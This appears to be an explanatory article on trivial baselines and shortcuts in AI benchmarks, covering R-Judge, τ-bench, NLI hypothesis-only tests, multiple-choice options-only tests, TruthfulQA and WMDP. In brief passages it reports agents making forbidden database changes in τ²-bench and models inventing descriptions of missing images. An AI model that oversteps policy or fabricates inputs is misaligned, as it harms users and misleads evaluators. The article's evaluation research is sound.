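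A solver that answers "unsafe" every time flags every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals π, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In the current version of R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, which gives an F1 of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the 21 models it tested on R-Judge scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

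The floor for F1 is the score from flagging every record as unsafe. If π is the share of records that are unsafe, a solver that flags a random share *q* of all records has an F1 of about 2π*q*/(π + *q*), which rises steadily as *q* increases. A coin toss scores 0.51, so it would not have revealed the problem. The floor also depends heavily on the mix of records. If 90% of them were unsafe, flagging every record would score 0.95.

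Wang and colleagues also report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe records a model flags and the share of safe records it clears. A solver that flags a share *q* of the records without looking at them gets *q* on the first and 1 − *q* on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any *q*. The table compares the constant answer with three of the models. The models' recall figures, and the F1 scores of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano, follow from the other published numbers.

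| Solver | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records cleared | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 39% | 79% | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini tie on F1, though Llama flags almost every record and o3-mini rarely flags a safe one. Balanced accuracy separates them, and it correctly ranks GPT-4.1-nano above the constant answer. It doesn't settle which model to use, because o3-mini missed 45% of the unsafe records, and someone who cares mainly about missed dangers may still want a different model.

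### Agents that do nothing

An AI agent takes actions with tools, so the nearest thing to a constant answer is to take no action. In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer service representative who talks to a simulated customer, has a policy to follow and can change records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and on some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer a required piece of information. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

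The score an empty run earns depends on the tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that an empty run satisfies 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, or 4.3%. The share is far higher on the airline tasks, where Zhu and colleagues found it to be 38%.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 14 runs of language models on the 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven of the models scored below the silent agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. The silent agent gets all its points on tasks that call for no change and no message, and it fails every other task. GPT-5 tries to help on all of them and can lose points on both kinds, so its lower total doesn't show that it is a worse airline agent. A single total hides this difference, even when corrected for chance, so the two kinds of task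 need separate scores.

The refusal tasks do test something, because real agents do make changes they should refuse to make. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded every database change in 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without added safeguards, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. An agent that reads the policy and declines deserves to pass, but an agent that crashes before the first message may pass too.

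Zhu and colleagues' lab, UIUC Kang Lab, has published a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from reaching 38%. It is included in *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code that accompanies their paper. The official benchmark still seems to have the weakness. Its developers' page, Sierra Research's *τ-Bench*, announces more than 75 task fixes in the latest version, τ³-bench, such as removing wrong expected actions and clarifying instructions, but doesn't mention this issue. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, all to the customer's instructions or the gold actions. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the airline tasks in the March 2026 release still rely on the same two checks, the final database and the required information.

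*Veritas* (November 2026) reported that the correct solution to 24 of the airline tasks, nearly half, leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison on those tasks. Its score could be lower than nearly half, because it would fail any of the 24 that also require it to tell the customer something.

Better task design can remove this floor. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a suite of 20 tasks whose graders require at least one valid action. The paper tests each refusal task with a run that finishes without refusing or changing anything, which the grader must fail. When a benchmark can't avoid the problem, UIUC Kang Lab asks its makers to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, next to the models' scores.

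An agent can also look capable because of the program around the model. On ComtradeBench, which tests whether agents can collect trade records from an unreliable data service, Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8, while Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5. The surrounding program did the hard parts for all three by retrying failed requests, turning pages, removing duplicates and submitting the result. After the researchers gave those jobs to the models and graded the submitted records against the true ones, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974, where 1 is perfect.

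### How much of the gain does a simple method recover?

Beating a trivial baseline is a low bar for a strong model, and the more useful comparison is often with a cheap method that does learn from the data. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, define *simple baseline strength* as

(simple − trivial) / (strong − trivial),

where each word stands for that method's score. The trivial predictor gives a constant answer, such as the most common class or the average value in the training data, or follows a fixed rule. If it scores 60%, a simple model 84% and a deep neural network 90%, then the simple model recovers 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the gain. Chance-corrected accuracy is the same ratio with a perfect solver in the place of the strong model.

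The ratio can also be applied to older results. On LAMBADA, choosing a random word from the passage is right 1.6% of the time, choosing the most frequent word is right 11.7% of the time, and the best reading network of 2017 scored 49.0%. Choosing the most frequent word achieves 21% of the network's gain over random choice, so most of that gain came from something more than picking repeated words.

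Ellington and colleagues collected 36 prediction tasks from papers that presented new deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They gave Claude Opus 5 five attempts per task to write a baseline, which had to run within 30 minutes on ordinary processors without pretrained models. Across the tasks, simple baseline strength had a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks.

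Some of these baselines are not very simple. The prompt specified a reasonable model, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a valid score used PyTorch, a neural network library. Another 23 attempts produced no valid score. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. The baselines also needed data to learn from. On a separate set of nine tasks, the median strength was 0.88 with the papers' full text and data, and 0.17 without the training data. The baselines are much stronger than guessing, so a high ratio means that the published method added little to the score, not that the task is trivial.

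The ratio becomes unstable when the strong model barely beats the trivial one. If their scores are 62% and 60%, each percentage point the simple model gains equals half the scale.

### Shortcuts that guessing misses

A benchmark can pass all of these checks and still have a shortcut. Suppose that 50 of the 200 questions in the reading test begin with "Why", and that the longest option is correct on all of those and on none of the others. Always choosing the longest option gets 50 right, which is the chance level, so a tester who tries only that rule will conclude that length doesn't help predict the answer. But a solver that picks the longest option on the "Why" questions and guesses among the other three options on the rest gets about 100 right without reading any of the passages.

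Few testers would think of that rule, and there are too many such combinations to try by hand. A partial-input baseline given everything except the passages could learn the rule from examples.

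## What does it mean if a model answers with part of the question hidden?

A partial-input baseline given only the options would miss the "Why" rule, because the rule also depends on how the question begins. The result of a partial-input test therefore depends on which part of each item the tester leaves visible.

The meaning of the result also depends on whether the tester trains the model. In the original form of the test, the tester trains a new model on items with part of the question hidden, and that model can learn patterns that exist only in this benchmark. Many testers now skip the training and prompt an existing language model to choose among the options without the question. A prompted model hasn't learned the benchmark's patterns this way, so it can miss one that a trained model would find. But it may answer correctly from its broad knowledge of the world, or because it has memorised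 the item.

The floor is usually the chance level for multiple-choice tests and the majority-class baseline for tests that use the same few labels for every question.

### Sentence pairs without the first sentence

Researchers worked out much of this on *natural language inference*. Each example pairs two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

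The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) was the largest early benchmark of this kind. To build it, researchers showed paid online workers the caption of a photo and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The one that might be true adds that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

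Nobody should be able to label these hypotheses without the caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the hypothesis's words and pairs of neighboring words. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later benchmark that workers wrote in the same way from more varied texts, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI with a neural network.

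The clues come from the workers' habits. Poliak and colleagues found "Nobody" in 52 SNLI hypotheses, all of them contradictions, and "sleeping" in 108, of which 88% were contradictions. The photos mostly show people doing things, so a quick way to contradict a caption is to write that the person is asleep. Mentions of cats are also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Words such as "tall", "sad" and "because" are signs of neutral sentences, where workers added a detail that the caption didn't confirm or rule out. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are signs of entailment. The instructions may have caused some of this, since their example described two dogs running through a field as "There are animals outdoors."

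Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must have come from many small clues.

Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten data sets, and the network beat the majority-class baseline on six. In one of the six, a program had made the hypotheses by swapping single words. The swaps often produced bad grammar, and the ungrammatical hypotheses usually did not follow from the premise. In another, the hypotheses were statements such as "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false. The network scored 86.6% on this set, above the best published result for models that read both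 sentences (80.6%). A person who knows what experts and campaigns are wouldn't need the premise either. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias from a telltale "Nobody", because it comes from facts about the world rather than from how workers write.

### How much did full models rely on the clues?

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into *easy* pairs, which their classifier had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and *hard* pairs, which it had mislabeled. They tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best one scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the first MultiNLI test set, it scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

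They concluded that the models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis and owed most of their success to the easy pairs. The second point follows mostly from the number of easy pairs, which make up 67% of the SNLI test set and supply 72% of the best model's correct answers. The first point is probably too strong. The clues led the classifier to the wrong label on every hard pair, so a model that used only those clues would have scored close to zero there. A model that gets 72.7% must be using the premise much of the time. The 21-point gap between easy and hard pairs does suggest that clues helped on the easy pairs or misled on the hard ones, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. For example, most pairs with a wrong gold label would end up among them.

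This agrees with what Srikanth and Rudinger found more directly, by editing the premises of 600 items and checking how a model responded.

A simpler check is to train the same model twice, once on full items and once on partial ones, and compare the scores. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) did this for a benchmark whose writers tried to fool a model in three successive rounds. On the first round's items, the model scored 71.3% with both sentences and 51.0% with the hypothesis alone, so it had made good use of the premise. The two scores were 43.3% and 42.6% on the second round's items, and 43.0% and 41.5% on the third's. The full model still beat chance (about 33%) in these later rounds, but it could have scored nearly as well without the premise.

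### Items written by language models

Language models now write many benchmark items, and their writing has its own patterns. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as the SNLI workers and about a third of the same captions. They then trained BERT, a language model, on the hypotheses alone. BERT scored 72% on the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% on the three machine-written sets.

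When GPT-4 wrote contradictions for a training set, it most often wrote that the people were swimming in a pool. The phrase occurs more than 10,000 times in that set, and about a third of the contradictions contain the word "swimming". A simple classifier limited to ten words scored above 60% on each machine-written set, but barely beat the majority-class baseline on SNLI.

Checking items individually would not have exposed the problem, because a contradiction about swimming is fine on its own and becomes a flaw only when many others repeat the idea. When Proebsting and Poliak reviewed 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with the labels on 94.3% of GPT-4's pairs and 92.7% of SNLI's.

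### Multiple-choice tests without the question

In a multiple-choice test, the usual partial input is the list of options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had its own training items, they trained the model on those. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test items and scored it on the other half.

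The last column of the table corrects the published scores for guessing with the formula from the previous section.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
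| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

In HellaSwag, a model must choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. A language model wrote the wrong endings, so a trained classifier may only need to tell machine-written endings from real ones. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. When shown only the endings, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better, scoring 93% against 87%. The cleaning removed items that were easy to guess but left, or even strengthened, a pattern that a model could learn.

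MMLU consists largely of exam questions in 57 subjects. The makers of MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, which raised the number of options per question from four to ten. This cut the chance level from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Training mattered here as well, since Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted rather than trained. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images, the model scored 51% without seeing the image or the question.

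Chandak and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds on the share of items that a model can solve without the question, because a better classifier might solve more. The scores are lower bounds only after correcting for guessing, which reduces the share for MMLU from about two fifths of the items to about a fifth. Chandak and colleagues also note that a language model that sees the whole item doesn't necessarily use any of these patterns.

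### Is inferring the question cheating?

Unlike trained classifiers, recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) used this text to study how models choose when the question is missing, in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They prompted 12 models with samples of 1,000 items from ARC (a test of school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. Given only the options, all 12 beat random guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

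One of the researchers sorted 180 pieces of this reasoning by strategy. Some were plainly superficial. One model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". Another item asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

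More often, the models did something closer to what the test was meant to measure. They recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or inferred the question and answered it. When they guessed the question on ARC and then answered correctly, the guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that a good score from the options alone does not by itself show that a benchmark is flawed.

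What it means for a model to answer correctly with part of the question hidden depends on what people want to infer from the full score. A model that can reconstruct a school science question from its four options and answer it has learned some school science. But if a model can answer a question about an image from the options alone, that item doesn't test whether the model can interpret images.

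The evidence from the written reasoning has limits. A model's stated reasons need not be its real ones, although these passed three checks, including one in which GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. The models may also have seen some of the items in training, which Balepur and colleagues could not rule out. The figures of 83% and 9% also don't show whether a model guessed the question before or after choosing an option. A model that picks the right option for a bad reason can easily think of a question that it answers, and that question will tend to resemble the real one, while a question built around a wrong option will not.

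That last problem is more serious for *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit that turned the comparison into a rule. *BenchMarker* had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer items from 12 benchmarks without the question and then guess the question. It counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models answered correctly and guessed the question wrong.

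In one of their examples, the answer choices are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling. But a model that took the shortcut and then had to suggest a question could well suggest one about recycling too, and the rule would clear the item.

Under this rule, the audit counted only 6% of TruthfulQA items as having shortcuts, even though models answered 83% of them without the question. The figure was 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 31% for HellaSwag and 34% for GoldenSwag, so the cleaned version of HellaSwag was again no better than the original. The AI judge that compared the guessed questions with the real ones agreed with human reviewers 82% of the time, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed 64% of the time.

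The audit also tested whether models do better on the items flagged for shortcuts when they can see the whole question. Across all benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items. On TruthfulQA, they did worse on the flagged items, scoring 60% against 78%. If the models had been using the shortcuts whenever they were available, the flagged items should have been easier. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models, but neither did removing the same number of items at random, so that result is weaker evidence.

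### Shortcuts in a test of truthfulness

TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception, and developers cite scores on it as evidence that a model is truthful. In its first multiple-choice version, wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. One item asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of its four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Only one option can be correct, so both of these must be wrong. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that ruling out equivalent options and picking the odd one out could score 79.6% without the question. A language model applying these two rules got about two thirds right, still far above the 22% expected by chance.

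In reply, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, written by the benchmark's makers, introduced a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. Nearly all the models tested scored higher on it than on the old version. The paper argued that the extra options had therefore not been helping the models, and that past results were probably valid.

But guessing also succeeds more often with two options. A model that scored 60% on the old version by knowing some answers and guessing the rest would get about 74% on the new one. If it rose only to 65%, its score would still be higher, even though the old version had inflated its score. The comparison does rule out a model that got nearly all of its old score by picking the odd one out and knew little else, since its score would have dropped.

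The new version has shortcuts too, as the 83% in the table shows. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that people can understand. They gave a simple statistical model six facts about each answer, such as its length, how many negations it contains and how much it hedges. Without the question or the competing answer, the model correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where chance is 50%. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

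This is partly due to the subject, because the true answer to a question that invites a misconception is often "No", as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, a model that has learned to deny things would look more truthful on this test than it is, and its score would not carry over to questions where the surprising answer is "Yes".

The audit's figure of 6% is consistent with this. Options in TruthfulQA often repeat the question ("No, water cannot be turned into wine"), so almost any model can infer the question from them, whether or not it used the question to choose an answer. The same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, and a model that has memorised an item will reconstruct its question too. On this benchmark, a correctly guessed question is therefore poor evidence that the model answered properly.

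### Shortcuts in a test of dangerous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but safe to publish. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe. Shortcuts generally raise scores, so they don't undermine the conclusion drawn from a low score. They do weaken the evidence that a high-scoring model has the knowledge, and they make it harder to tell how much knowledge a safeguard has removed.

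In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three models only the answer options from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% and the other two scored 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the chance level of 25%. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%. Memorisation cannot easily explain Llama's score, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

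All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing them. O'Brien and colleagues classed these questions as open to shortcuts and scored their own models separately on the other 868. They had trained those small models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, to test whether filtering can keep a model from learning dangerous biology.

| Training data | All questions | 405 that models answered blind | Other 868 |
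|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the full set, the unfiltered model scored 28 points above chance but only 7 above the longest-option rule, and below Llama 3.3's score with part of the question hidden. Its 43.2% on the other questions is better evidence that it knew some biology. The measured effect of the safeguard also depends on which questions are used. The stronger filter lowered the score by 13 points on the full set and by nearly 9 on the 868.

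The middle column is evidence in the dispute about what blind success means. On those 405 questions, the stronger filter removed about half of the model's lead over chance, from 48 points to 24. Removing biology from the training data should have made little difference if the models had answered from superficial cues such as length. On the other 868 questions, the filter also removed about half of the lead, from 18 points to 10. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the loss, because extra training on such questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by only about two points each.

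So the "shortcut" questions seem to depend on knowledge of biology about as much as the others do. One asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option is the longest, but it is also the only accurate description of the enzyme, so a model can use knowledge of the enzyme to choose it without seeing the question.

Developers still report results on complete WMDP sets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives accuracy on all 408 chemistry questions. The blind scores above are for biology only, so they don't provide a floor for that result.

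### When the partial-input test finds nothing

Feng and colleagues built two artificial data sets to show how much a partial-input test can miss. In the first, they copied each SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with that label. A model given only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, because each hypothesis appears with three different labels, but a model that is also given the premise can read the answer from it.

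Hiding the hypothesis instead would expose that trick, so the second data set splits the answer between the two sentences. The premise contains one code word (A, C or E), the hypothesis contains another (B, D or F), and the combination determines the label.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
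| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a model given only an A or only a B still has three equally likely labels to choose from. In the most extreme version, the nine combinations are the whole data set. A model given either half alone can't score above 33% on it, but a model given both can score 100% by memorising the nine cases, without understanding the text.

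Real benchmarks contain milder versions of the same thing. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on only the SNLI hypotheses, and it scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, all of which a tester would have called hard.

In one of these items, the premise describes a boy hanging on a pole and smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." Given only the hypothesis, the model answered entailment, because the most similar training sentences about crying boys were labeled entailment. With the word "camera" added, it correctly answered contradiction. In the training data, children near a camera were usually smiling, so a hypothesis about crying was usually false. The model needed one word from each sentence to use this pattern, so a test that hides the whole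 premise cannot detect it.

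## How are particular biases in the data found and measured?

A partial-input baseline that beats chance shows that part of each item contains clues to the answer, but not what the clues are. Benchmark makers have to identify those clues before they can rebalance or rewrite their items.

### Comparing a benchmark with its source

One way to find an odd feature is to compare how often it occurs in the benchmark and in the pool the items came from. Paperno and colleagues did this for LAMBADA, where an unusually high share of the answers are names that occur earlier in the passage. Any selection step can have a side effect like this, including one meant to remove a bias.

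VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, such as how many of an object there are or how far apart two objects are. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a shorter version by removing 2,768 questions that looked answerable without the video. Medium-difficulty questions about relative direction fell from 7.4% to 2.3% of the test, while easy ones rose from 4.2% to 9.0%. Because the mix of questions changed, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and Brown and colleagues released the shorter one as a separate benchmark.

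This comparison can't reveal a bias that the pool shares. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2, so a solver can get most of them right by always answering "two". If the filmed rooms usually contain two of the object being counted, the benchmark will match the pool despite this bias.

### Does one feature predict the answer?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test of whether a feature helps a solver find the answers. They assume that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should make any answer more likely. Take the *n* items that contain the feature. Let *p̂* be the share of them with a particular gold answer, and *p*₀ the share to expect if the feature carries no information. Then

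*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

measures the difference between the two shares in standard deviations, so a *z* of 1 is an ordinary chance fluctuation.

CV-Bench, an image benchmark, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that included them. Here *p̂* is 60/64 = 0.9375 and *p*₀ is 0.5. The denominator is √(0.25/64) = 0.0625, so *z* = 0.4375/0.0625 = 7. A fair coin tossed 64 times would land heads at least 60 times in about one of every 27 trillion attempts. In the 42 questions that included a bookcase, it was never the closer object, which gives a *z* of −6.5. The formula treats the questions as independent, so these figures overstate the evidence if several questions share a photo.

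Gardner and colleagues also model how such a bias could arise. Suppose that books are closer in half of all candidate questions, and that the makers throw out a share *r* of the questions in which books are farther away. Books are then closer in a share 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining questions. To reach CV-Bench's share of 0.9375, *r* would have to be 0.93, meaning that the makers would have thrown out 93% of the questions with books farther away. Gardner and colleagues don't believe that people really build data sets this way, but the model gives a sense of how large the imbalance is.

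A high *z* doesn't identify the cause of a correlation. People may tend to photograph books from close up and bookcases from across the room. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that a model should learn some such correlations, for example that people are usually happy to receive a gift. That is a good reason not to remove every correlation from training data. But CV-Bench is meant to test whether a model can judge depth in an image, and whatever the reason for the pattern, a solver that always picks the books doesn't need the image.

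### Trying thousands of features

Testing many features will produce some high values of *z* by luck. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words from SNLI's sentence pairs at a significance level of 1%, at which about 280 harmless words would fail the test for any one label. They therefore applied the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This lowers the level to 0.01/28,000, or about 1 in 2.8 million, and raises the *z* needed to flag a word from 2.3 to about 5. The *z* for books in CV-Bench would exceed even this threshold.

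With three equally common labels, *p*₀ is one third. The corrected test then flags a word that occurs 100 times if at least about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times the threshold is only 36%. The test therefore finds common words that appear with one label only slightly more often than chance. In SNLI, the words with the highest *z* for the neutral label were "for" and "to". Earlier searches missed words like "for" because they ranked words by mutual information, which in a balanced data set depends only on *p̂*. They also needed an arbitrary cutoff for rare words, since a word that occurs once always has a *p̂* of 100% for its label.

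The number of flagged words is a poor measure of how biased a data set is, because *z* grows with the square root of *n*. If CV-Bench had only 16 questions about books and the books were closer in 15 of them, *p̂* would still be 0.9375 but *z* would be 3.5, too low to pass the corrected threshold. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole data set.

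To see whether models learn such slight biases, they tested an SNLI-trained model on single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* against the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Ordinary SNLI items are pairs of sentences, so the effect there may be different.

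*CKBP v2* (2023), for example, applied the test to its benchmark of commonsense knowledge. It tested 3,852 words, ignored any that occurred fewer than 20 times, and found 83 that predicted the label. It concluded that the effect on the benchmark was small because these words are infrequent. That is reasonable for each word separately, but many infrequent clues can add up, as they did for the classifier that correctly labeled 67% of SNLI from the hypotheses alone, and only a trained baseline can measure their combined effect.

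### Features that only work together

A data set can pass every single-word test and still have a shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with four training texts for judging whether a phrase is positive or negative.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so *z* is zero for all of them. A model can still get every label right by memorising the word pairs. It will then probably call "not very good" positive, because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

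One can also test pairs of words, but 28,000 words form 392 million pairs, and the correction has to cover them all. With two equally common labels, a word that always appears with the same label must occur 25 times before the corrected test can flag it. A pair must occur 44 times, and most pairs are much rarer than that. Balancing the data for every pair and every longer combination wouldn't solve the problem either, because, as Schwartz and Stanovsky point out, a model can learn nothing from data in which no combination of words predicts the label.

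### Training a blind model on the test itself

Instead of listing features in advance, Brown and colleagues let a language model search for patterns. They call their procedure the Test-set Stress-Test, and it uses a method known as cross-validation:

1. Split the benchmark's questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and gold answers of four parts, without any images or videos.
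3. Score the model on the fifth part.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the model until every part has been the fifth part once.

Every question then has a score from a model that didn't train on it. Brown and colleagues call this the question's *bias score*, *s*(*x*). For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model assigns to the gold option. For a question with a numerical answer, it is partial credit that rises as the model's answer gets closer to the right one. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

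A high bias score can mean that the model learned something from the other questions or that it already knew the answer. To separate these, Brown and colleagues run the same model without this training and subtract the resulting *zero-shot* score. The difference is what the model gained from the test's own patterns. The last column of the table lists the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions without images or videos, which is a different measure and isn't directly comparable with the other columns.

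| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

Programs wrote most of the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, and both benchmarks have strong patterns that a model can learn. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the text of MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images in many subjects, yet GPT-4o answered more than half of them without the images. Most of that score must have come from GPT-4o's earlier training, either through knowledge of the subjects or memorised questions. Scores without visual input also rise with the size of the language model on MMMU but stay flat on VSI-Bench, which is consistent with knowledge helping only on MMMU.

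Rebalancing the answers would weaken the patterns in VSI-Bench, but it would not fix an MMMU question that a model with broad knowledge can answer from the text alone.

An ordinary blind test can miss this difference. MMStar contains questions selected to require the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B without images scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

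Models can still answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the images, even though its makers began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on its 1,730 questions. GPT-5.1 scored 48% without the images and 76% with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50% and 68%, and Gemini 3 Pro 45% and 81%. When the images were missing, the models often described one anyway and reasoned from it. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in only five. A test that withholds the images and asks for a guess can therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark a model can answer without them.

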